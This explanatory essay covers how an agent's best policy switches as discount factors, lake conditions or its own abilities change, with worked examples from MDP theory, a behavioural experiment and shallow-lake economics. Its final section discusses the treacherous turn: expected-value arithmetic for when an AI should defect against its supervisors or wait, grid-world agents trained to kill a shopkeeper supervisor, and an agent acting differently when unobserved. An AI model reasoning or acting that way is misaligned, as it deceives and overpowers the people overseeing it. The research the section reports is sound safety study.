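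Two policies can switch rank only a limited number of times as γ changes. For any fixed policy, the score from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, because it solves linear equations whose coefficients contain γ. The difference between two policies' scores is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. Lippman showed in 1968 that two policies can switch rank at most 2n + 1 times from a given starting state, where n is the number of states. Turner reduces this to 2n − 1. He argues that the difference has at most 2n zeros, one of which is always at γ = 0, where only the shared starting state counts.

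Multiplying by the number of pairs of policies gives a bound on all shifts:

(2n − 1) × Σₛ (number of pairs of distinct visit patterns from s),

where a visit pattern describes how often, and how soon, a policy visits each state. This is finite but can be enormous. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 policies. If they all produced different patterns from every state, the bound would be about 100 million. Turner conjectured that the true numbers are much smaller, with at most n − 1 shifts for each pair and a total that grows no faster than n².

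### Where the switches lie

A bound on the number of switches does not say where they are. Here is an example adapted from Turner's proof. If the agent goes left, it gets 0.1 now, nothing at the next step, and 1 at every step after that. If it goes right, it gets nothing now, 1 at the next step, and nothing after that. The scores are

left: 0.1 + γ²/(1 − γ)

right: γ.

Left is best when γ is below about 0.115, right is best up to about 0.435, and left is best again above that. An agent with γ = 0.95 that faces a risk h therefore goes left when the risk is below 54 percent, right when it is between 54 and 88 percent, and left again above 88 percent. It goes left at low risk for the steady income and at very high risk for the 0.1. A tester who tried risks of 20 and 90 percent would see the same action twice and might conclude that nothing changes in between. Checking the two ends was enough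 in the courier's road network because travel times changed linearly.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that for any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, there is a decision process with only two policies in which the best policy switches at exactly those points. One policy gives a fixed reward immediately, and the other gives a sequence of rewards, so its score is a polynomial in the discount factor γ. You can choose the rewards in the sequence so that the polynomial crosses the fixed reward at those points.

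For instance, suppose one option gives 1,000 now, and the other gives 181 now, 1,810 at the next step, and a loss of 1,000 at the step after that. The second option is better only when the effective discount factor is between 0.90 and 0.91. For an agent with γ = 0.95, this happens only when the risk per step is between about 4.2 and 5.3 percent. Even then, the agent gains at most 0.025 on a score of 1,000. A switch can therefore gain the agent almost nothing, and the narrow range of risk can make it very hard for anyone else to find.

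Turner also proves that if you draw the rewards at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a shift at any discount factor chosen in advance is zero. This only rules out an exact tie at that discount factor, and there may still be a shift at a value very close to it.

### When more patience stops mattering

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in any decision process with finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The best policy for the last segment, which extends up to 1, is Blackwell optimal.

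Ties can make it easy to misjudge where that last segment begins. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options whose scores at discount factor γ are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first option is best up to γ = 0.25, the second from there to 0.5, and the first again from 0.5 onward. But the third ties with the first at γ = 0.75, so an agent with that discount factor may choose it even though it is not Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the point above which every best policy is also Blackwell optimal. In this example, that point is 0.75.

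If you know this number, you also know how much risk an agent can face without changing its policy. An agent whose γ is above the Blackwell discount factor γ_B keeps to a Blackwell-optimal policy as long as

h < 1 − γ_B/γ.

In the first example γ_B is 0.5, and for γ = 0.95 this gives the same 0.474 as before.

For larger problems, you may have only an upper bound on γ_B. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound holds however the states connect, as long as the rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. But it is extremely loose. In the first example, which has three states and no reward above 2, it shows only that γ_B is below about 1 − 10⁻¹⁸.

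In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) get a much tighter bound on γ_B by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They show that the last switch occurs at a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients of limited size. Together with a standard bound on the roots of such polynomials, this puts γ_B below 0.962 in the same example, which still guarantees nothing about an agent with γ = 0.95.

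Better proofs can help only up to a point, because the last switch sometimes does occur that close to 1. One example in Allamigeon and colleagues works like a staircase. With suitable numbers, the agent can stay at the bottom for a reward of 0 or attempt to climb for a reward of −1. The attempt succeeds only if a coin lands heads 19 times in a row, and any tails sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The staircase has 20 states, and climbing becomes worthwhile only when γ is within about two millionths of 1. An agent patient enough to climb would stop trying if it faced a risk of a few millionths per step.

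Similar thresholds arise in training language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to make models reach correct answers in fewer steps, and warns that a discount factor (γ) too far below 1 may favor shorter but less successful reasoning. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time after 100 steps and 90 percent of the time after 1,000. The longer reasoning scores higher only if γ is above about 0.99987. Here the designers set γ as part of the objective, so changing it changes the objective. Cutting off the model's reasoning at random would have the same effect while leaving the objective fixed.

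### An agent on a treadmill

Examples with many switches take some effort to build. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) expect, from experience, that the best policy in most real problems will change gradually as the rewards or the environment change, with only a few jumps. They say that one can contrive exceptions, but that they do not see them in practice.

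In their example of a jump, an agent can go down to a room with a reward of 1 or up to a room with a reward of 10. A treadmill in the upper doorway pushes the agent back. If the agent is faster than the belt, it should go up, and if it is slower, it should go down. At most belt speeds, a small change in speed doesn't change the best policy, but when the two speeds are nearly equal, a slightly faster belt reverses the agent's direction. Slowing the agent slightly would have the same effect, so a change in the agent's own abilities can also cause the jump.

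The agent turns around while it could still cross the belt, because discounting reduces the value of a reward that takes many steps to reach. Suppose that the belt is nine meters long, γ is 0.95, and the agent can reach the lower room and its reward of 1 immediately. If the agent gains one meter per step on the belt, it crosses in 9 steps and the reward of 10 is worth about 6.3. If it gains 0.3 meters per step, it needs 30 steps and the reward is worth about 2.1. At 0.2 meters per step, it needs 45 steps and the reward is worth slightly less than 1, so the agent chooses the lower room. Its best score therefore declines smoothly to 1 instead of falling suddenly from 10 when crossing becomes impossible, and anyone who measured the two Q-values could see the switch coming.

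All of this assumes that the agent knows the belt's speed. Ingebrand and colleagues point out that a policy can only adapt to conditions it has information about, and they supply that information by computing a short description of the current environment from data. Without this information, an agent might walk onto a belt it cannot cross.

### People and an opponent that never forgives

In *Facing the Grim Truth* (2026), Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko tested whether people switch at the theoretical threshold when the chance of further rounds changes. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer. In each round, both sides choose to cooperate or defect. The player earns 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. A player who defects while the computer cooperates earns 120, and one who cooperates while the computer defects earns 15.

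The computer played *Grim Trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the player defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. The players knew this and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ. Since players didn't have to guess what their opponent would do, the game became a small Markov decision process with two states, depending on whether the player had already defected. The continuation probability δ corresponds to 1 − h, and there is no other discounting.

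Always cooperating is worth

75 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 75/(1 − δ),

and defecting from the start is worth

120 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ).

The first is larger when δ is above 0.5. Because δ stays the same throughout a game, the player faces the same problem in every round that follows cooperation. A player who maximizes expected points should therefore either always cooperate or always defect.

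The main experiment had 100 university students and 149 online workers. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. The best policy was to defect throughout the games at the four lowest probabilities and cooperate throughout those at the two highest. Only two students and one online worker did exactly that.

Most people did respond to δ, but gradually. First-round cooperation rose from about 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7 among the students, and from about 26 to 74 percent among the online workers. More than half of each group cooperated at δ = 0.4, where defecting is better. The researchers then ran a version with 101 new students, longer games, and probabilities up to 0.85. Nearly half of these students cooperated at 0.4, and only 78 percent did at 0.85. Neither experiment used a probability between 0.4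 and 0.67, so they can't show whether cooperation rises faster around 0.5.

The gradual curve is unlikely to come only from people switching sharply at different thresholds, because many people changed their choices within a single game. About half of the people in the main experiment cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which can only lose points against this opponent. Most people started at least one game by cooperating and then defected later. Duffy and colleagues interpret much of this as an attempt to guess the final round and defect just in time, as if a game that had lasted a while were due to end. People did this more often as they gained experience.

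Mistakes were most common where they lost the fewest points. At δ = 0.4, always cooperating earns 15 fewer expected points than always defecting, and at δ = 0.1 it earns 40 fewer. At δ = 0.7, always defecting earns 60 fewer points than always cooperating. But the size of the loss can't fully explain the mistakes, because people made the fewest first-round mistakes at 0.1, even though a mistake loses more points at 0.7. Risk aversion doesn't explain the extra cooperation, since it would make people defect more.

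The researchers propose that people perceive the payoffs with some noise and fill in the rest with habits from outside the laboratory. This produces a smooth curve much like the courier's randomized rule, which flattens as perception gets noisier. Differences between people fit this idea. Among the online workers, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased cooperation by about 63 percentage points for those who scored high on a test of reflective thinking, and by about 33 points for the rest.

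## A lake manager who switches between protecting and polluting

The planning agents in the last section moved between a few separate states, whereas a shallow lake changes continuously. Economists have long used shallow lakes to study a planner with two very different good plans. Farmers around the lake spread fertilizer, and rain washes phosphorus from the fields into the water. A manager decides how much phosphorus to allow by weighing the farmers' gains against the harm to tourists and people who fish.

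Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, reviews this problem. In the standard model, the lake follows

ds/dt = a − bs + s²/(1 + s²),

where s is the concentration of phosphorus in the water and ds/dt is its rate of change. The *loading* a is the inflow of phosphorus from the fields, and it is the manager's action. The *sedimentation rate* b is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water. The last term stands for feedbacks that keep a dirty lake dirty. It is close to zero in clean water, climbs steeply at middling concentrations, and levels off at 1. All of these quantities are in scaled units.

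The feedbacks come from the lake's plants and animals. As phosphorus builds up, algae cloud the water, and the large water plants die for lack of light. The tiny animals that eat algae then have fewer plants to hide among, so fish eat more of them, and the algae spread further. The mud also mixes into the water more easily without plants to hold it down.

The manager's welfare at any moment is

W = log a − cs².

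The first term is the farmers' benefit, and each extra unit of loading adds less to it than the one before. The second is the harm from pollution, and c is the weight the manager gives it. A manager who plans over time also discounts later welfare at a rate ρ.

The parameters c and ρ are part of the objective, while the sedimentation rate b and the starting concentration s are world conditions. Studies of the lake vary all four, often in the same diagram, but a change in the manager's behavior counts as a switch only if it is a response to b or s.

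Gromov and Upmann (2021) show in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* how b combines several physical quantities. Faster sinking or outflow raises it, and a mud bed that can release more phosphorus lowers it. So b may change because someone diverts a river, or because decades of farming have filled the mud with phosphorus.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

If the loading stays constant, the lake settles where inflow and losses balance:

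a = g(s), where g(s) = bs − s²/(1 + s²).

When b is above about 0.65, each loading has one steady state, and a slight increase in loading raises phosphorus slightly. When b is lower, some loadings have three steady states, and the lake moves toward the cleanest or the dirtiest and away from the middle one.

When b = 0.57 and the loading rises very slowly from zero, the concentration climbs gradually to about 0.37, which it reaches at a loading of 0.0905. Just beyond that loading, the clean steady state no longer exists, and the concentration climbs to about 1.18. This loading is a *tipping point*, a critical value at which the lake moves from one kind of steady state to another.

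If the loading is lowered back to 0.09, the lake stays polluted. Only when the loading falls below about 0.065 does the concentration drop, to about 0.16. The same loading can therefore go with a clean or a polluted lake, depending on the lake's history, an effect called *hysteresis*. Wagener finds it for b between 0.5 and 0.65. When b is 0.5 or less, a polluted lake can stay polluted even if the loading falls to zero.

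The tipping point is a property of the lake and would exist even if nobody managed it. The manager is indifferent between protecting and polluting at a different point.

### Choosing one loading forever

Suppose that the manager has to choose a single loading and keep it forever, and cares only about welfare once the lake has settled. Replacing a with g(s) turns welfare into

W = log g(s) − cs².

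At the best plan, a small change in s must leave W unchanged, which gives

g′(s)/g(s) = 2cs, with g′(s) = b − 2s/(1 + s²)².

This equation can have two solutions that are each better than anything nearby, one clean and one polluted. The manager has to compute W for both. With c fixed at 0.35, the calculation gives:

| b | Plan | Loading a | Concentration s | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | clean | 0.090 | 0.34 | −2.446 |
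| 0.57 | polluted | 0.294 | 1.89 | −2.468 |
| 0.58 | clean | 0.094 | 0.35 | −2.409 |
| 0.58 | polluted | 0.302 | 1.86 | −2.405 |

The best plan switches from clean to polluted when b, the rate at which the lake cleans itself, passes about 0.578. Between b = 0.57 and b = 0.58, the amount of pollution the manager allows under the best plan more than triples and the concentration in the lake rises more than fivefold, while welfare only goes from −2.446 to −2.405.

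A higher b improves both plans, but it improves the polluted one more. If the manager holds s fixed while b rises slightly, the loading can rise by s times the increase in b, so W rises at a rate of s/a. This rate is about 3.8 for the clean plan and 6.4 for the polluted one, because the polluted lake contains more phosphorus for sedimentation to remove. By the envelope theorem, these rates are also the slopes of the value function on either side of its kink at the tie.

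Two of Wagener's examples also differ in whether the best policy keeps the lake clean. With b = 0.52 and c = 1.3, the best loading is about 0.07 and the lake stays clean. With b = 0.6 and c = 0.35, a polluted lake is best. The second manager also cares much less about the lake, so these examples don't show what a change in b does by itself.

The starting concentration matters too. At b = 0.57, a loading of 0.090 keeps a clean lake clean but leaves a polluted lake at a concentration of about 1.18. Before using the clean plan there, the manager would have to hold the loading below 0.065 for a while. If b is below 0.5, even that may not work. If it doesn't, the manager can't use the clean plan, and the best score drops abruptly, as the courier's did when the van became too heavy for the bridge.

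### An optimum at the edge

At b = 0.57, the best loading is 0.0902 and the tipping point is 0.0905, only 0.3 percent higher. Wagener finds this closeness fairly typical. Near the tipping point, a little more loading adds a lot of phosphorus, and the harm from each extra unit rises without limit. The farmers' gain from an extra unit changes much less, so on the clean side the harm and the gain often balance just below the tipping point.

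Such an optimum is very fragile. If the manager believes b is 0.57 but it is really 0.569, the tipping point is about 0.0901, so the loading of 0.0902 is too high. The lake drifts, slowly at first, to a concentration of nearly 1.2, and welfare falls from about −2.45 to −2.90. For the manager, that loss is as bad as cutting the loading by more than a third with no benefit to the lake. An error of 0.2 percent in b is enough to cause it, and so is a small random shock that the model leaves out.

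A manager who is unsure of b could leave a safety margin. A loading of 0.085 would keep the lake clean as long as b is at least about 0.555. At b = 0.57, it lowers welfare to −2.489, a small loss compared with tipping the lake. But the polluted plan scores −2.468 and has no tipping point nearby. A manager who insists on this margin would therefore do better to pollute, even though a manager who was certain of b would protect the lake. So doubt about the conditions can cause a switch even when the conditions stay the same.

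A manager who keeps measuring the lake could notice trouble and cut the pollution flowing into it in time. Growing fluctuations can also give early warning of a tipping point.

### When the loading can change over time

A manager who can adjust the loading chooses a whole schedule a(t) to maximize

∫ e^(−ρt) (log a(t) − cs(t)²) dt, from t = 0 onward.

Wagener works through the case b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.03. In the long run, the best policy leads either to a clean lake with s ≈ 0.35 and a loading of about 0.08, or to a polluted lake with s ≈ 1.76 and a loading of about 0.21. If the lake starts below a concentration of s ≈ 0.85, the manager keeps the loading low enough to reach the clean state, but if it starts above, the manager loads it heavily and lets it become polluted. At s ≈ 0.85, the indifference point, both schedules are equally good and the best loading jumps.

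Economists often call this a *Skiba point*, after a 1978 paper by Skiba. Mathematicians know it as a Maxwell point.

To find the two schedules, the manager needs the *shadow value* p, which is the change in total future welfare from one more unit of phosphorus in the lake. It is negative. The best loading satisfies 1/a = −p, so that the farmers' gain from an extra unit equals the future harm. Combining this with the rule for how p must change over time, known as Pontryagin's maximum principle, gives two equations:

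ds/dt = a − g(s)

da/dt = 2csa² − (ρ + g′(s))a.

Every best schedule satisfies both equations, but so do many bad ones. The candidates for the best schedule are the paths that end at a steady state of both equations. *Numerical computation of the optimal vector field in a fishery model* (Grass, 2010) describes a way to compute these paths. The method starts at a steady state, where the path is simply to stay put. It then shifts the starting point by a small step and solves the equations again, using the previous path as the first guess. Repeating this extends the path as far as possible.

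In Wagener's case, for starting concentrations between 0.58 and 1.21, there are candidates that lead to each of the two outcomes, and the manager has to compare them. This doesn't require adding up welfare over the whole future. For a candidate path that starts at concentration s with loading a, total welfare is

(log a − cs² − 1 + g(s)/a)/ρ.

The indifference point is the starting state at which the best candidate paths to the two outcomes have the same value. Grass first estimates this point from the two curves, then solves for both paths at once, requiring them to start at the same state and have the same value.

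This formula also shows why the two plans start so differently. For a given s, the expression falls as a rises toward g(s), and then rises again. So if two different loadings give the same value, one is below g(s) and the other is above it. The loading g(s), about 0.048 at s = 0.85, would keep the lake as it is, so one of the two best plans starts by cleaning the lake and the other by polluting it further.

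The best policy moves the lake away from the indifference point on both sides, so the lake crosses that point only if something else pushes it. Suppose a manager has been cleaning up a lake and has reached s = 0.80 when a flood washes in enough phosphorus to raise s to 0.90. The manager then stops the cleanup and increases the loading, although c has not changed.

A more precise solution of the equations puts the clean steady state at s = 0.345, slightly beyond the tipping point at s = 0.344. No constant loading could keep the lake there. The policy can hold it there by cutting the loading whenever the concentration rises, but the lake could still tip if the manager stops measuring and responding.

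### How an indifference point is born

A *bifurcation* of the best policy is a change in the number or type of its long-run outcomes as a parameter varies. Kiseleva and Wagener (2015), in *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields*, characterize the bifurcations that typically occur in problems with one state variable when one or two parameters change. For the discounted lake, Wagener lists three types of policy:

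- There is one long-run outcome, and the lake reaches it from any start.
- There are two outcomes with an indifference point between them, where the loading jumps.
- There are two outcomes with a *repelling* steady state between them. The loading changes continuously, but the lake moves away from the repelling state on either side.

Lowering b, the rate at which a lake cleans itself, can be enough to give the lake two possible outcomes instead of one. Graß (2018), in *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat*, keeps c at 0.5 and ρ at 0.03. At b = 0.75 there is one outcome, at s ≈ 1.2 according to the steady-state equations. At b = 0.65 there are two, at about 0.45 and 1.44, with an indifference point between them. So when the lake cleans itself more slowly, the manager starts to protect lakes that are already clean.

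Suppose that b gradually falls through this range. At first, a manager whose lake is at the clean steady state gains by leaving it and polluting. This gain shrinks as b falls and reaches zero at the bifurcation. Just below that value of b, staying is better only at the clean state and at starting points close to it, so the manager's behavior changes only for this narrow range. The edge of the range is the new indifference point, and it moves away from the clean state as b falls further.

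At the moment of the tie, a path on the graph of s against p leaves one steady state and runs exactly into the other. Grass uses this path to locate the bifurcation in the fishery model, where a manager decides how much to fish on a coral reef. The amount of algae determines how many fish the reef can support. When the algae level, a world condition, falls below about 7.35, a second outcome with fewer fish appears, along with an indifference point.

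Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener (2009), in *Genesis of indifference thresholds and infinitely many indifference points in discrete time*, prove a similar result for a manager who acts in separate periods. Exactly at the bifurcation, there are infinitely many indifference points, but both plans at each point lead to the same final state. They therefore reserve the term *indifference threshold* for a point where the plans lead to different final states. Their lake example varies c, so it shows what happens when the manager's priorities change. The bifurcation occurs at a c of about 0.154.

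The third type of policy, with a repelling state, is easy to miss if you look only for jumps in the action. Two lakes that start just on either side of the repelling state get almost the same loading at first, but one ends up clean and the other polluted. Near the repelling state, the manager keeps the loading almost constant for a long time, in effect postponing the decision, whereas a manager near an indifference point commits to one side right away.

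Wagener reports that repelling states typically occur with high discount rates, and jumps with low ones. This compares managers with different objectives. *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model* (2010) also compares managers with different objectives when it reports that a proportional increase in the weight on the lake can asymptotically offset a higher discount rate.

### Tracing the boundary

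The tie between the clean and polluted plans at b ≈ 0.578 is one point on the curve that separates protecting from polluting. Each c in some range has its own value of b at which the two plans tie. *Continuation methods* trace such a curve from a single known point.

For the constant-loading manager, the boundary is where the polluted and clean plans give equal welfare. The simplest way to trace it is to change one parameter by a small step and solve for the value of the other that makes welfare equal again, using its previous value as the initial guess. Raising c from 0.35 to 0.36, for example, moves the tie from b ≈ 0.578 to b ≈ 0.592. Each step also requires updating both steady states, because welfare depends on them.

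This method fails if the curve turns back on itself, because there is no solution near the next step in the same direction. A better method estimates the curve's direction from its last two points, steps that way, and then searches at right angles to the step for the exact boundary, so it can follow the curve around a bend. Tracing a bifurcation of the dynamic policy takes more computation, because whole paths have to be updated as well.

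### Random shocks

Real lakes have wet and dry years. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023) adds random variation to the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the manager maximizes expected welfare. With any amount of noise, the value function has no kink and the best loading no longer jumps, but when the noise is weak, the loading still changes steeply near the indifference point of the model without noise.

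Without noise, the lake settles into one state and stays there, but with noise, a run of shocks eventually carries it across a *regime-switching threshold*, which takes the place of the indifference point. The lake then stays near the other state until another large fluctuation moves it back. Koutsimpela and Loulakis simulated 1,000 moves from clean to polluted and found that the waiting times closely followed an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, a lake that has been clean for a long time is no more likely to tip tomorrow than one that has just become clean.

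With b = 0.65, c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.03, a lake with weak noise is mostly polluted. As the noise grows, concentrations are low more of the time, until the lake's only typical state is clean. But very high concentrations also become more likely, so an average over many years could make a noisy lake look safer than it is.

### Mud and neighbors

The basic model treats the amount of phosphorus in the mud as fixed. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2026) uses a model based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and first compares two fixed amounts. With 179 units in the mud, the best policy always leads to a clean lake, with 0.85 units in the water. With 240 units in the mud, there are two stable outcomes, at 0.60 and 4.65 units in the water, and an indifference point at 1.46. So if the water starts with 2 units, the manager cleans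 it up when the mud holds 179 units but pollutes it further when the mud holds 240.

In the scaled model, the extra phosphorus in the mud lowers b from about 0.60 to 0.45. In the example from Graß, a lower b made the manager protect more lakes. Here it makes the manager give up on some, because a polluted lake with a lower b is harder to restore. How a fall in b changes the manager's choice therefore depends on the other parameters and where the lake starts.

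When the mud can also change, another kind of indifference point can appear, called a *weak* Skiba point, where two equally good plans lead to the same clean lake. Cai and colleagues describe a 2017 result by Grass and colleagues for a lake that starts with 240 units of phosphorus in the mud. One plan cleans the water quickly and then lets the mud adjust. The other keeps the water polluted while the mud slowly loses phosphorus, and cleans it later. A slight change in the starting conditions can make one plan better than the other, so it can determine whether people near the lake live with dirty water for a long time or hardly at all.

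When several communities share a lake, each one's world conditions include what the others do. Suppose n identical communities each choose a constant loading, and each gets the full benefit of its own loading but counts only its own share of the harm. Wagener shows that any possible outcome must solve the same equation as for a single manager who gives the lake a weight of c/n. Adding a second community therefore has much the same effect as halving c, even though nobody's objective has changed. A solution is a possible outcome only if no community would gain by choosing a different loading.

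The outcome also depends on whether the communities can adjust their loading as the lake changes. With two communities and 179 units in the mud, Cai and colleagues find two stable outcomes if each community commits to a schedule in advance. If each instead bases its loading on the current state of the water, the only outcome is a clean lake with 0.88 units, close to the 0.85 they would reach by cooperating.

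When the communities commit in advance and the mud can change, welfare itself also jumps at one boundary. This is consistent with the maximum theorem, which assumes that an agent's score changes continuously with conditions. Each community's score depends on its neighbor's loading, which also jumps at this boundary.

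## A simulated agent that turns on its supervisor once it is able to

The lake manager changed plans because the lake changed, but an agent may also change plans because its own abilities grow. The agent on the treadmill, for example, heads for the better room once it walks fast enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates with people while it is weak and pursues its own goals at their expense once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this change in behavior, with no change in goals, the *treacherous turn*.

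Bostrom imagines researchers who test an AI in a closed environment and find that it behaves better as they make it smarter. They conclude that smarter AI is safer and let it out. But the trend holds only up to a "pivot point", beyond which more intelligence makes the AI more dangerous.

The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference entry, gives two reasons why an agent's behavior might change at some level of ability. The agent may gain most by trading with others until it is strong enough to take what it wants. It also has reason to seem friendly until it can resist its operators, who could otherwise shut it down or change its goals.

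### The odds at which defection pays

Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 to the agent, successful defection is worth 100, and failed defection is worth −50. If p is the chance of success, defecting is worth

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50,

which is more than 10 when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.39, defecting is worth 8.5, so the agent cooperates. At p = 0.41 it is worth 11.5, so the agent defects. The agent gains only 1.5 by switching at 0.41, but the people who relied on its cooperation may lose far more.

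The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. He proposed an alternative to the treacherous turn, the *sordid stumble*, in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it can deceive anyone. Overconfidence could cause a stumble in our example. An agent that believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.1 expects to get 25 from defecting, but the true expected value is −35. Its operators would probably discover its goals in time.

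An agent that expects to grow stronger may instead wait well past 0.4. Suppose that cooperation pays 0.5 per step, which adds up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.95, and that the chance of success rises by 0.02 per step. Defecting now is still worth 150p − 50. Cooperating for one more step and then defecting is worth

0.5 + 0.95 × (150(p + 0.02) − 50),

which is larger as long as p is below 0.78. Until then, the better odds are worth more to the agent than the delay costs.

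### Link and the shopkeeper

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy model of the treacherous turn with characters from the video game *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The agent, Link, gets a reward for each heart it collects and a small penalty for each step without one. A shopkeeper wants Link to put crystals in a hole, and gives Link hearts from a machine in return.

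Link would do better if it ran the machine, so the shopkeeper surrounds the machine with ice. A bow somewhere on the map can break the ice, but it can also kill the shopkeeper. Banning the bow would put some of the crystals out of reach, because they are behind ice too. The shopkeeper also has a button that ends Link's current life with a large penalty. These precautions make misbehavior harder, but they also mean that Link has to kill the shopkeeper before it can use the machine, instead of simply walking to it.

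Michaël Trazzi programmed a version of this model in 2018. Link moves around a 6-by-4 grid for 200 steps and has a bow from the start. He gains 1 point for each heart and loses 0.1 for most other actions. For the first 100 steps, an arrow kills the shopkeeper only half the time, and Link loses 10 points for a failed shot. After that, he has a "bow of light" that always kills. He loses 100 points for using the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive. The map resets after each heart, so the shopkeeper comes back.

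With the ordinary bow, Link would fail once on average before each kill, and so lose about 10 to gain a heart worth 1. Even at a success rate of 90 percent, he would lose about 1.1 per kill through failures, so the break-even rate must be about 90 percent or higher. The bow of light raises the rate from 50 to 100 percent in one step.

Trazzi trained Link with *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects them after each action. In the first 1,000 episodes, Link learned to earn hearts by delivering crystals, and gradually learned that it could kill the shopkeeper. After 2,000 episodes, it delivered crystals for the first 100 steps of an episode, then killed the shopkeeper and used the machine. But according to Ashcraft and colleagues, Link had memorized one sequence of actions and failed completely if it started from a different square.

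### Trying to get the turn from a neural network

Ashcraft and colleagues wanted to know whether deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, would also produce the turn. The agent would have to do the intended task at first, then gain a new ability and use it against the supervisor to get more reward. They count this as a true treacherous turn only if no one trained the harmful behavior into the agent.

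They changed Trazzi's grid to make turning on the supervisor easier to learn. They randomized the positions of Link and the main objects so that no memorized sequence would work. They set the rewards so that, once Link had the bow of light, killing the shopkeeper and using the machine always gave a higher reward than delivering crystals. Then they trained Link with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that gradually makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

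Link never learned to turn on its supervisor. It had trouble learning even to deliver crystals, and once it had learned that, it stopped exploring and kept delivering them after it got the bow of light. The researchers suggest that neural networks may poorly handle rewards of very different sizes, that the penalty for each step may obscure other rewards, and that the important events may happen too rarely to learn from.

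They then trained an agent on both behaviors. In four copies of the grid, Link never had the bow of light and earned rewards only for the delivery task. In four others, Link had the bow from the start and earned rewards only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They trained a second agent the same way, but only from starting positions where the machine gave more reward, and a third to imitate a hand-written program. They tested each agent for 100 episodes in each of three settings. An episode succeeded if Link shot at the shopkeeper when it had the bow of light and not before.

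| Agent | Never has the bow of light | Always has it | Gets it partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with both rewards | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Same, with restricted starts | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Trained by imitation | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Hand-written program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two agents had never received the bow of light partway through an episode in training, yet they usually combined the two behaviors correctly. This is weak evidence about switches under a fixed objective, because the researchers used different rewards in grids with and without the bow.

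The failure to get a true turn is evidence about the training more than about the incentives. The hand-written program earned an average of 28.9 when it got the bow partway through and 18.0 when it never got the bow and only delivered crystals. Turning on the shopkeeper was clearly the better policy, and an agent that always chose the best action would have done so, but the training did not find that policy.

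The researchers had the same difficulty with Absent Supervisor, a simpler grid from Google DeepMind. The shortest path to the goal crosses a square the supervisor doesn't want the agent to step on, but the agent loses reward for stepping on it only if the supervisor is there. When the researchers put the supervisor in a random half of the training episodes, the agent learned to take the long path when supervised and the short one otherwise, with no errors. They do not count this as a true turn, because the training still mixes supervised and unsupervised episodes.

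This work was part of TrojAI, a US government program on hidden behaviors planted in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that the team never saw an agent naturally turn on its supervisor in the environments it explored, even though the rewards favored doing so.

### Trial and error or foresight

Trazzi's agent, Link, learned to turn on the shopkeeper, but this may not be what Bostrom had in mind. Bostrom's AI works out in advance that defection will benefit it, whereas Link tried killing the shopkeeper during training and was penalized when it failed. Critics objected that Link had only learned a conditional policy of delivering crystals when it has one bow and shooting the shopkeeper when it has the other. One of them thought this was closer to Goertzel's stumble, since the agent had to misbehave openly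 to learn.

Trazzi agreed that a real turn requires the agent to predict the payoff of defecting before it tries. He had already pointed out that Link doesn't model the shopkeeper or conceal any intentions, but he saw the demonstration as a step toward an agent that would do both. Someone else defended the demonstration by suggesting that the training episodes could represent what an agent imagines before it acts for real. Ashcraft and colleagues claim only that their own agents behave as if a turn had happened, but they think future work may produce a real one.

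*AI Risk Demos* describes a grid where an agent earns rewards by pushing blocks into a hole, though its designers want it to push in only one. An agent that learned by trial and error took perhaps 100,000 attempts to find a plan for pushing in more. A planning agent with a model of the grid could find the same plan by searching through possible moves before making any of them.

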